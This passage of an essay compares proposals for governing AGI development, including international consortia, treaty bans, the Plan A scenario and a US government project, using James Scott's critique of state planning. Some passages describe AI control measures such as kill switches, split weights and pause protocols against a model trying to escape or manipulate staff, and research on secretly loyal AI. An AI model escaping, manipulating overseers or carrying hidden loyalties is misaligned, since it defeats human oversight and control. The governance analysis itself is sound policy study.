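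MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move on only after proving them safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Its first products would probably be scientific advances, such as medical treatments, which members would share equitably. Hausenloy and colleagues set no date or condition for ending the monopoly.

They also give no voting rule. They describe how MAGIC should choose its scientists but not how governments would make decisions, and they expressly set political feasibility aside. *Taking control* (2023), which promotes the same consortium, promises "democratic oversight" and would let innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts judge it safe. It does not specify which leaders would decide, or what they would do if they disagreed. Baruch and Gromyko spent much of 1946 arguing about this problem.

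The secrecy rules make the gap more serious. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept "lifestyle monitoring" and face possible imprisonment for disclosing what they knew. Non-compete clauses would keep them from similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many countries would take part in the moratorium but few in the most advanced research. An ordinary member government would then enforce the ban on its own companies while relying on others to tell it what the consortium was doing.

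MAGIC would also have to widen the ban over time by lowering the compute threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. A university group that began well below the threshold might be above it a few years later without having changed anything.

Hausenloy and colleagues defend the idea by pointing to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* turns to an international monopoly because it finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a better defense of the monopoly than the Montreal Protocol, because members would at least get the technology that a prohibition would deny them.

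MAGIC is one version of the idea loosely called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for exclusive control, since nobody else has a collider like it. But that is because of the cost, as no treaty forbids anyone to build one, whereas MAGIC's monopoly would be imposed by law.

The other version does resemble CERN. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of countries other than the United States and China pool their computing power and talent to train competitive models. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside those two. It names CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, and Airbus is the more revealing one because European countries founded it to compete with Boeing. A shared laboratory of this kind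 would not prohibit anything, so it has little in common with Scott's schemes. It also would not address the original fear, because the least careful developer could carry on and would face one more competitor.

### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, covers power in much more detail. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so the numbers are not a settled position, but they show what an international project might look like if the United States had to agree to it.

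There would be nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the last four matter to the supply of chips. Taiwan, which matters more than any of them, is left out to make it easier for China to join later. Votes follow ownership, as follows:

| Holder | Share |
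|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals (only countries may vote) | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision even if every other country opposed it. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block a major decision.

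That last check is fragile because it appears in Forethought's summary of the proposal but not in the draft treaty in the appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under that wording, the United States could ignore its fellow founders if it won about 15 percent of the votes elsewhere. The omission may be an oversight in a rough draft, but it determines whether Canada or Germany has any real power.

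Forethought's proposal relies on physical and technical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. These measures would protect the other founders if the United States tried to seize the system after building it. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might well refuse the kill switches. Under a milder alternative, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own.

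Existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would build the models under contract, but the consortium would own them. Members would need its approval to train any model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The treaty would be interim, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

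The project would begin by accelerating AI development. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain enough of a lead to slow down later. Forethought says it would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over the process, including the ability to stop. But the acceleration would come first, and the benefit would depend on the members later choosing to slow down or stop, perhaps after spending a trillion dollars on a single run.

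Forethought concedes that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the realistic alternative may be one country deciding everything. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same note, seems less sure in its footnotes that any such project is needed. Its author now puts more weight on the possibility that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

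### A ban with no builder

Some people want to ban advanced AI without creating a joint laboratory. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, proposed a worldwide ban on AI above a compute threshold, along with whistleblower protections and negotiations towards an agency to enforce the ban. A country could sign this treaty without deciding whether anybody should ever run a joint project.

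Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, takes the ban further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. Governments would reach the full agreement in stages. The plan is closer to Gromyko's proposal than to Baruch's, although it has the strict verification that Gromyko's lacked.

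An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the draft, they warn that they are not policymakers and have no expertise in international law, but the definitions in *Article II* show how much an agency could decide even if it built nothing. *Article II* defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would presume that a project was aiming at superintelligence if it exceeded the limits without the agency's explicit authorization, even if the developer's intentions were entirely harmless.

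By Scott's criteria, a ban has one clear advantage over a monopoly. Nobody ends up owning the most powerful technology in the world, so no ambitious member can seize it. But a ban would need the same inspectors to monitor chips and the same penalties for violators. Somebody must also decide when it is safe to resume development, and whoever has that power will control the beginning of superintelligence even if they have never trained a model. MIRI's agreement could lead straight to a monopoly if its members then decided that only one project should go first.

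### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that fits neither category. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, sets out the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries would find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centers that both could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on training and selling their own models, but under a common ceiling on capability that both governments would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s everyone would pause once AIs roughly matched the best human minds, and use those AIs to work on alignment.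 Around 2040, if the researchers were very certain they had succeeded, humans would hand the AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments kept control of day-to-day policy.

Other countries would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would get data centers, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for obeying the rules. He says that including them is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI anyway. Indian and EU officials would probably object to that remark.

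Plan A does more than MAGIC to keep knowledge circulating. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the plan would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but would make them publish the research behind their closed models. The AI Futures Project expects this to leave about ten companies, in three to six countries, with at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. One reader of the announcement instead wanted to require security clearances and impose criminal penalties for spreading AI research. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether systems were safe.

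Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans fail when someone works through how to carry them out. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* does this to Kokotajlo's own plan and finds that it has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, Chinese regulators approve a new training method that American regulators want to ban, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. The general rule is that a practice is banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. Each government can also disable the other's chips, but would lose its own by doing so. The critic asks whether the plan would lead to regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

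The critic doubts that anyone could fill the gap, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. The Security Council veto raised the same problem in 1946. Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose, that he would welcome a better design, and that transparency with improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation. He may be right about the last point, but a government would want to know how it could lose a dispute before it gave a rival the power to shut down much of its economy.

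Friedman makes a related objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can reveal that a country has broken the agreement, but it cannot give countries a reason to keep it as leaders, technology and relative power change. Legibility is one of Scott's central terms, and the objection is close to his point that a government can see everything and still fail to make its scheme work.

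The plan's supporters are not especially optimistic about its chances. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh calls an international slowdown the best of four broad strategies and the least likely. The United States and China have since agreed to talk, but they have not announced a shared ceiling, joint inspections or anything else that Plan A would require. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

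### Comparing the designs

Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model (2025), by contrast, would leave AGI to private companies. These would operate under an agreed legal framework, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom offers the model as an alternative to projects modeled on CERN or Intelsat and to a wartime-style national program, mainly for the period before and around the arrival of AGI. He accepts that it would not suit anyone who thinks development should stop.

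The table shows grades for each design on three of the four features. It leaves out imposed legibility because every design with a compute limit needs some way to track chips. The grades are fairly rough for the less detailed proposals.

| Design | Confident master plan | Concentrated authority | Sidelined local actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Partial: it goes by stages, though only the United States could easily stop partway | Strong: one authority, no veto, severe punishment | Partial: governments negotiate the terms but cannot refuse later decisions |
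| MAGIC | Partial: research stops if safety proofs fail | Strong as drafted, because no voting rule lets members stop it | Strong: outside developers must close, and few members see the research |
| Shared laboratory | Absent: the project leaves the world's arrangements open | Absent: others may build their own | Absent: countries can stay out and carry on |
| Intelsat for AGI | Partial: members must renegotiate an interim treaty | Partial: founders can block major decisions, but the United States makes the rest | Partial for late joiners, strong for countries that the project shuts out |
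| MIRI's agreement | Partial: the goal is fixed, but governments proceed by stages | Partial: an agency enforces the ban but has no AI of its own to use against its members | Partial: developers cannot refuse, though inspectors would need their expertise |
| Plan A | Partial: the ceiling rises step by step and can stop | Absent between the two governments, strong for everyone else once they agree | Partial: companies keep working and the public sees the research, but other countries barely vote |
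| Open Global Investment | Absent: companies and investors decide as they go | Absent: several companies can compete | Partial: influence depends on money |

No design is rated "strong" for its master plan, which distinguishes them all from Nyerere's villages. Their designers intend to stop if things go badly, but it is less certain that they would, because each project also has a reason to keep going. MAGIC would have an expensive laboratory with no other work, the Intelsat project would have spent enormous sums, and the AI Futures Project worries that a slow Plan A would collapse before it achieved anything.

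The designs differ much more in how they distribute authority. Those that concentrate it least, the shared laboratory and Open Global Investment, also do the least to stop a reckless developer. This tradeoff is inherent, because an arrangement that can stop every dangerous project needs somebody with the authority to block all of them. The only open choice is how many people must agree before a project is blocked.

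### Members and outsiders

People who favor an international project have a reasonable answer to the worry about concentrated power. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single one, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a group of them is also unlikely to agree to set up a dictatorship. This fits Scott's view that representative institutions were the best protection against high modernism. A project that four governments can halt is an improvement on a private team that destroys the world's chips.

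However, the argument works much less well for everybody else than for the founders. If an American company refuses to sell its best AI to Indonesia today, Indonesians can try another American company, buy from a Chinese one or download an open-weight model. Under the Intelsat design, the members vote on whether Indonesia is in good standing. If it is not, it loses its share of the profits, its access to the project's models and all AI-related trade, and it has no other supplier. The founders have enough votes to decide this among themselves.

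Adding members does not solve this problem and may make it worse. A larger membership strengthens the checks inside the project but leaves fewer alternatives outside it. A project with three founders would leave many competitors outside, while one that included every country able to build advanced AI would leave none. A villager in Dodoma would have gained little if Tanzania's planning ministry had needed eight other ministries' consent before moving him.

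Unlike a villager, Indonesia has an army, diplomats and trading partners, and it can complain in public. But the Intelsat project's method of persuasion resembles Tanzania's use of famine relief. The project would offer cheap AI and a share of new wealth only to countries that gave up building their own AI. If AI becomes as important as Forethought expects, a country could be free to refuse that offer but unable in practice to go without its benefits.

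A court that the founders did not control could hear appeals from countries that had lost their good standing. The project could also place working facilities in countries outside the founding group, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic plants, so that those countries would still have facilities if the founders turned against them. Either change would lower the grade for outsiders from strong to partial. Both changes would also make the project slower and harder to keep secure, and would give the United States even less reason to join.

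At the moment, a country's influence over such a project depends mostly on what it can withhold. Forethought advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use the leverage they have because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. The Netherlands could threaten to stop supplying the machines that print advanced chips. Most countries make nothing essential to the project.

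## National and allied government AI projects

A government could take over AI development within its borders without a treaty. Most proposals for this concern the United States, where many of the leading companies are. The best-known official call came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

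### How the government would take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest account of such a takeover in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast. He expects the US government to do little until there is a scare, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or proof that Chinese spies have infiltrated American AI labs, and then to act as abruptly as it did over COVID-19 in March 2020. He expects some kind of government AGI project to be running by 2027 or 2028.

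The companies would have to merge first. Aschenbrenner doubts that this needs literal nationalization. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the AI companies "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) join a joint venture with the big cloud-computing firms and the government. If they refused, the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which Hastings-Woodhouse explains lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and facilities and compel firms to accept defense contracts. A president could use the Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. This would be close to nationalization even if the government owned no shares. People disagree about whether the Act could be used this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

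The core research team, a few hundred people, would then move to a secure site. They would face extreme vetting, work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified material, and have less freedom to leave. The government would also guard the data centers. These measures are meant to prevent theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a project, claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

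Aschenbrenner is vaguest about the last step, deciding who gives the orders. He argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, so elected governments should command it, as they command armies. He would have Congress fund the project and suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials. But he does not say who could overrule the president or the project's director, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function. He still calls the government project the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he gives too little thought to a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

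### Rules for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to supply the missing rules. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, only on how to make such a project less dangerous. Her paper announces four priorities but sets out three. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, keep open the option of giving up the race, and plan from the beginning for the world after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features:

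1. Information escalation: technical teams report at fixed intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities.
2. Pause protocols: staff at any level can halt a training run, and longer halts need approval from more senior people.
3. Board oversight: a civilian board of technical experts, with powers set by Congress, approves large training runs and the use of new models inside the project.
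4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks whether the safety measures work, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division: analysts track foreign projects and plan for crises, including war threats and stolen weights.
6. A verification project: a national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a future agreement to limit AI.
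7. A plan for automated research: the project limits how much AI may speed up its own work, so that people can still review what it does.

Under the pause protocol, a junior engineer who suspects that a model in training is trying to break out of its environment would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the run. This colleague would have to stay away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer would then have perhaps an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If they found her concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. To restart the run, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe.

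Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Scott's planners gave people no such way to stop a scheme, as the Ruvuma villagers found when they protested about tobacco. A project that let its most junior staff stop work would make much better use of what they know, at least as long as their superiors did not punish them for false alarms.

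The rules would probably be hardest to follow when they mattered most. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that obeyed her rules would have to delay AGI, which she thinks it should accept. But a government that had founded the project to beat China would be under great pressure to lower the standard, especially if its intelligence agencies reported that China was close. Such reports can be wrong, and several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. This is why she wants the analysts who track rivals kept apart from the people building AGI, who would have a motive to exaggerate the rivals' progress.

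The board is the main protection against that pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints that body's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can come from one party. Her board could also forbid actions, which the existing one cannot do. The physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 also lacked that power, and many of their colleagues disagreed with their advice on using the bomb against Japan.

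### One project or several

The best argument for a single project is that it would end the race among American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was getting ahead, whereas a single project could set one threshold for everybody. Aschenbrenner adds that the United States may want to use part of its lead over China to solve safety problems, which separate companies could do only if they coordinated.

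Aschenbrenner also thinks that the need for security alone justifies the project, because private companies cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. A RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites supports his claim about companies, since it found that stopping such a service from stealing models may be impossible without government help. But a government can help several companies guard their models without merging them, as it already does with weapons manufacturers. Aschenbrenner also needs to show that one site would be easier to protect than five, and he does not really argue for this.

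Forethought's study *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralizing would be a bad idea. It finds the effects on racing and security unclear. Ending the race among American companies could intensify the race with China, for instance, and a single project might be better defended but also attract more determined attacks. The likely effect on power seems clearer, because separate projects limit what each other can do and a merger would remove that check.

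In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race to build superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other nuclear powers have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Those who expect the technology to be that powerful should also worry about losing control of it and about what it would do to democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation would serve American interests better than racing, provided each side could trust the other to hold back.

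This is a good argument against a public sprint to superintelligence. It is weaker against a government project that truly kept the option of stopping, although other governments might find it hard to tell such a project from a sprint. Hastings-Woodhouse's own list of crises includes a nuclear-armed country threatening to attack because it believes the American project is about to succeed.

### A coalition of democracies

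Some supporters of a national project would share it with allies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply chain for advanced AI, keep adversaries from getting it and use it to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Amodei did not say that the democracies had to merge their companies, so his proposal could involve one project or several. He has since become more worried about the speed of AI progress. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, quotes him as saying that "we must slow the pace."

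Aschenbrenner proposes an inner and an outer circle of countries. In the inner circle, Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democratic allies would join the United States in building superintelligence. He compares this to the secret Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. Countries in the outer circle, including some that are not democracies, would get peaceful uses of the technology. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on AI with both military and civilian uses.

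Requiring allies' consent would protect them better than promising to consult them, but only if they could enforce the requirement. Forethought's Intelsat design divides the model weights and includes kill switches for this purpose, but Aschenbrenner suggests nothing comparable. If all the data centers were in the United States, as he recommends, Britain or Japan could object to a decision but could not prevent it. Countries in the outer circle would have even less influence, because he would have the United States enforce the ban on rival projects "if necessary".

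### How a few people could capture it

Aschenbrenner answers worries about power by noting that the American military could already seize the country. Laws, courts and habits, including the willingness of generals to refuse illegal orders, prevent this. He contrasts these with the AI companies' special governance arrangements, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

The comparison depends on people being able to refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them stay at home. If AI systems did their jobs, a leader could depend much less on other people.

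They describe three dangers. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Somebody could build in a secret loyalty that ordinary testing would miss. A few people could also get exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. A merged project would make exclusive access easier to arrange, since no other American company would have a similarly capable system to detect or oppose that group's actions.

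Aschenbrenner relies on the same reasoning when he argues against leaving superintelligence to companies. He writes that a chief executive could overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. But an official in charge of the government's project would have automated staff too. If his argument holds, automation should also weaken the protection he expects from disobedient generals.

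Hastings-Woodhouse plans for an attempted coup inside the project, which she thinks might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but she leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper. Her rules are mainly designed to stop an AI from escaping its operators. The board can stop the operators from training or using a technically unsafe model, but it has no say over strategy, so a perfectly aligned model that helped the president evade an election would pass its tests.

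The remedies would have to be different. Congress could require the project to train models that refuse to help anyone take power illegally, and to let several independent groups inspect them for hidden loyalties. It could also prohibit anyone from using the most capable systems alone. These safeguards would be more reliable if the government bound itself to them before the project began, because afterwards the people they restrained could use very powerful AI to resist them.

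### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government has talked about a national AI project more than it has built one. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy would connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data for AI-assisted research. The program is large, but it leaves private companies free to train their own models.

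In June 2026 Trump began to talk about the government taking stakes in AI companies. OpenAI then proposed to give the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to a report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). The article calls this nationalization, which is an exaggeration, because a 5 percent shareholder can profit from a company but normally cannot tell it what to build.

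The US government came closest to taking control through an order that did not depend on ownership. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everybody.

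Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same. The government may have had better reasons than this account suggests, but the letter did not include them in any detail.

The order followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* says that Trump had told federal agencies to stop dealing with the company, and that the defense secretary had labeled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law to specify when and how.

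The policy that followed in the autumn was much gentler. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks, but seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term in the names of the new American bodies means AI in general and does not imply that anyone has built superintelligence.

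On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to write a report, and under its charter, it must look for better ways to respond to AI incidents under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton has rejected a pause. He wants to promote AI while making it safe, as the government did with aviation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

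The Department of Justice announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's link with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force deals with the misuse of AI and the theft of American technology, so it too leaves decisions about development to the companies.

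None of this amounts to nationalization. The government does not own the leading companies, direct their research or prevent them from competing, and Clayton's Force has no laboratory. The dates in Aschenbrenner's forecast have not passed, so it is too early to call it wrong, but the voluntary accord is much more limited than the voluntary merger he predicted. The June order is a better sign of what a future government might do, since the government needed only a letter to have two products withdrawn from the market.

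Political opinion may be moving in several directions. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while Adam Thierer opposed it in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. After the midterm elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would investigate the AI companies.

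### Secrecy and democratic checks

The grades below use the same scale as before. The American policy of November 2026 is hardly coherent enough to be a plan, but it is graded as one for comparison.

| Design | Confident master plan | Concentrated authority | Sidelined local actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Partial: leaders can delay a training run, but the goal is to win | Partial on paper, because Congress pays for it; strong if the project is secret | Partial for Americans, strong for countries that must give up their own projects |
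| Hastings-Woodhouse's rules | Partial: the project can abandon the race | Partial: an independent board can refuse to let work continue | Partial: staff can stop a training run, but outsiders have little say |
| Coalition of democracies | Partial: members agree on the goal and leave much of the method open | Partial: allies may have to consent, though the United States holds the hardware | Partial for allies, strong for countries whose projects the coalition suppresses |
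| American policy, November 2026 | Absent: companies choose their own course | Partial: companies compete, but the executive can withdraw a model and face a lawsuit afterwards | Partial: people can vote, sue and complain, but companies do not need their consent |

Scott thought high modernism could do some good where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. On that basis, an American project should be much less dangerous than Nyerere's villages. Its leaders would face elections, and Congress could cut off its funding.

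Secrecy would weaken these checks but not abolish any of them. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and says that this should not happen again. But he also wants security strict enough to defeat Chinese intelligence. Members of Congress could not openly debate classified test results, and newspapers would struggle to find out about them. Sen's argument about famine relies on reporters and voters being able to see hunger, whereas only people with clearance could see a failed alignment test.

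Anthropic's dispute with the government helps show what a merger would change. The public learned about the June order because Anthropic, as a private company, announced it, disputed the reasons for it and could go to court over how the government had treated the company. If Anthropic had already been part of a national project, the dispute would have been an internal matter between an official and a contractor. A dissent channel might have dealt with it, but voters would probably not have heard about it.

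### The existing concentration of power

A government project would take power from a small number of companies, so comparing it with an open market of many developers is misleading. Aschenbrenner expected the cost of computing to leave two or three leading players. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of powerful companies train the most advanced models today. Nobody elected the people who run these companies, and most people affected by their systems have no more say in their decisions than Tanzanian villagers had in the surveyor's plan.

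The companies may also find it no easier to stop than a government would. The *Common Dreams* article on public offerings reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. The article argues that such commitments and shareholders' demands would discourage any pause, even one that the company's safety researchers wanted.

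Moving from five developers to one would still be a serious change. A dissatisfied customer can now switch companies, and a worried researcher can take her knowledge to a competitor. The companies also lack police and armies. A national project would end most of that competition and give the best AI to the institution that already has the right to use force. These are two of the conditions that Scott's worst cases shared.

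Governments could gain some power to intervene without a merger. *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions "golden shares" that would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Kim's main model is Lilienthal's Tennessee Valley Authority, but public ownership of AI infrastructure on that scale would raise many of the same problems as the Project. A legal veto would raise fewer problems, because the companies would remain separate and could challenge it in court. But it would have to cover training and internal use as well as public release, since a sufficiently capable model could escape or be stolen before release.

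## Whether a critique of social planning reaches plans aimed at machines

Judging AI plans by Scott's four features assumes that his argument applies to them. He wrote about governments that rearranged people's lives, whereas a ban on the largest training runs would mainly affect a few data centers. Supporters of the ban could fairly reply that a book about villages and cities has little relevance to it.

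### The case for an exemption

Scott's explanation of failure applies to plans that must keep something working. A village depends on habits and know-how that no planner can write down, so it breaks down if people only follow the plan. A plan that only stops people from building certain machines does not have to keep a community running. Its designers need to know enough about the machines to recognize them, but little else.

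Parisian taxi drivers stop the traffic by obeying the whole traffic code, so the code would work very well for a city that wanted traffic stopped. In the same way, a crude limit on compute might be useless for running an AI industry but good enough for halting one.

Unlike villagers, chips also have no wishes, and no know-how that planners could lose by ignoring them. Scott writes that explicit rules take people further when a situation is "cut-and-dried", and counting chips seems much more cut-and-dried than farming.

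### Trees and corn

This defense can't rest only on the difference between people and things, because Scott's critique also covers things without wishes, such as trees. The first of his four elements is the administrative ordering of nature as well as society, and much of his evidence is about plants.

Officials were interested almost entirely in one number for the German forests, the revenue they could expect from timber each year. This number left out the fodder, fruit and medicinal bark that people collected there, along with the insects, birds and fungi. To estimate the timber stock, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of colored nails, one color for each of five sizes of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much wood a standard tree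 contained, and foresters used the resulting tables to estimate the yield of whole forests.

This did no harm until the foresters replanted forests to match the tables, mainly with Norway spruce. A crop could take eighty years to mature, and the first was so profitable that few people tried to bring back mixed woodland. The second crop grew much less well once the old forest's soil was exhausted, and Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters then put up nesting boxes for birds and introduced ant colonies, but they kept planting a single species.

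Peasants suffered much sooner than the trees did. They lost their grazing, food and medicines when spruce replaced the old woods, while the timber figures looked excellent. Many went on grazing animals and taking firewood illegally, which kept the foresters from carrying out their plan completely. But the second crop grew badly because the foresters did not understand the soil, not because the peasants resisted.

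American corn failed in a similar way with much less coercion. Just before a leaf blight struck in 1970, six hybrids accounted for 71 percent of the acreage. Breeders had developed most hybrids from the same genetic material, known as Texas cytoplasm, and the fungus that caused the blight attacked plants that contained it. Hybrids without it suffered only trivial damage. A committee of the US National Research Council thought the fungus had probably existed since the Pilgrims learned to plant corn, but had never before had such a uniform crop to attack. Breeders found the remedy in a rare Mexican variety, which existed only because generations of farmers had kept many kinds of corn.

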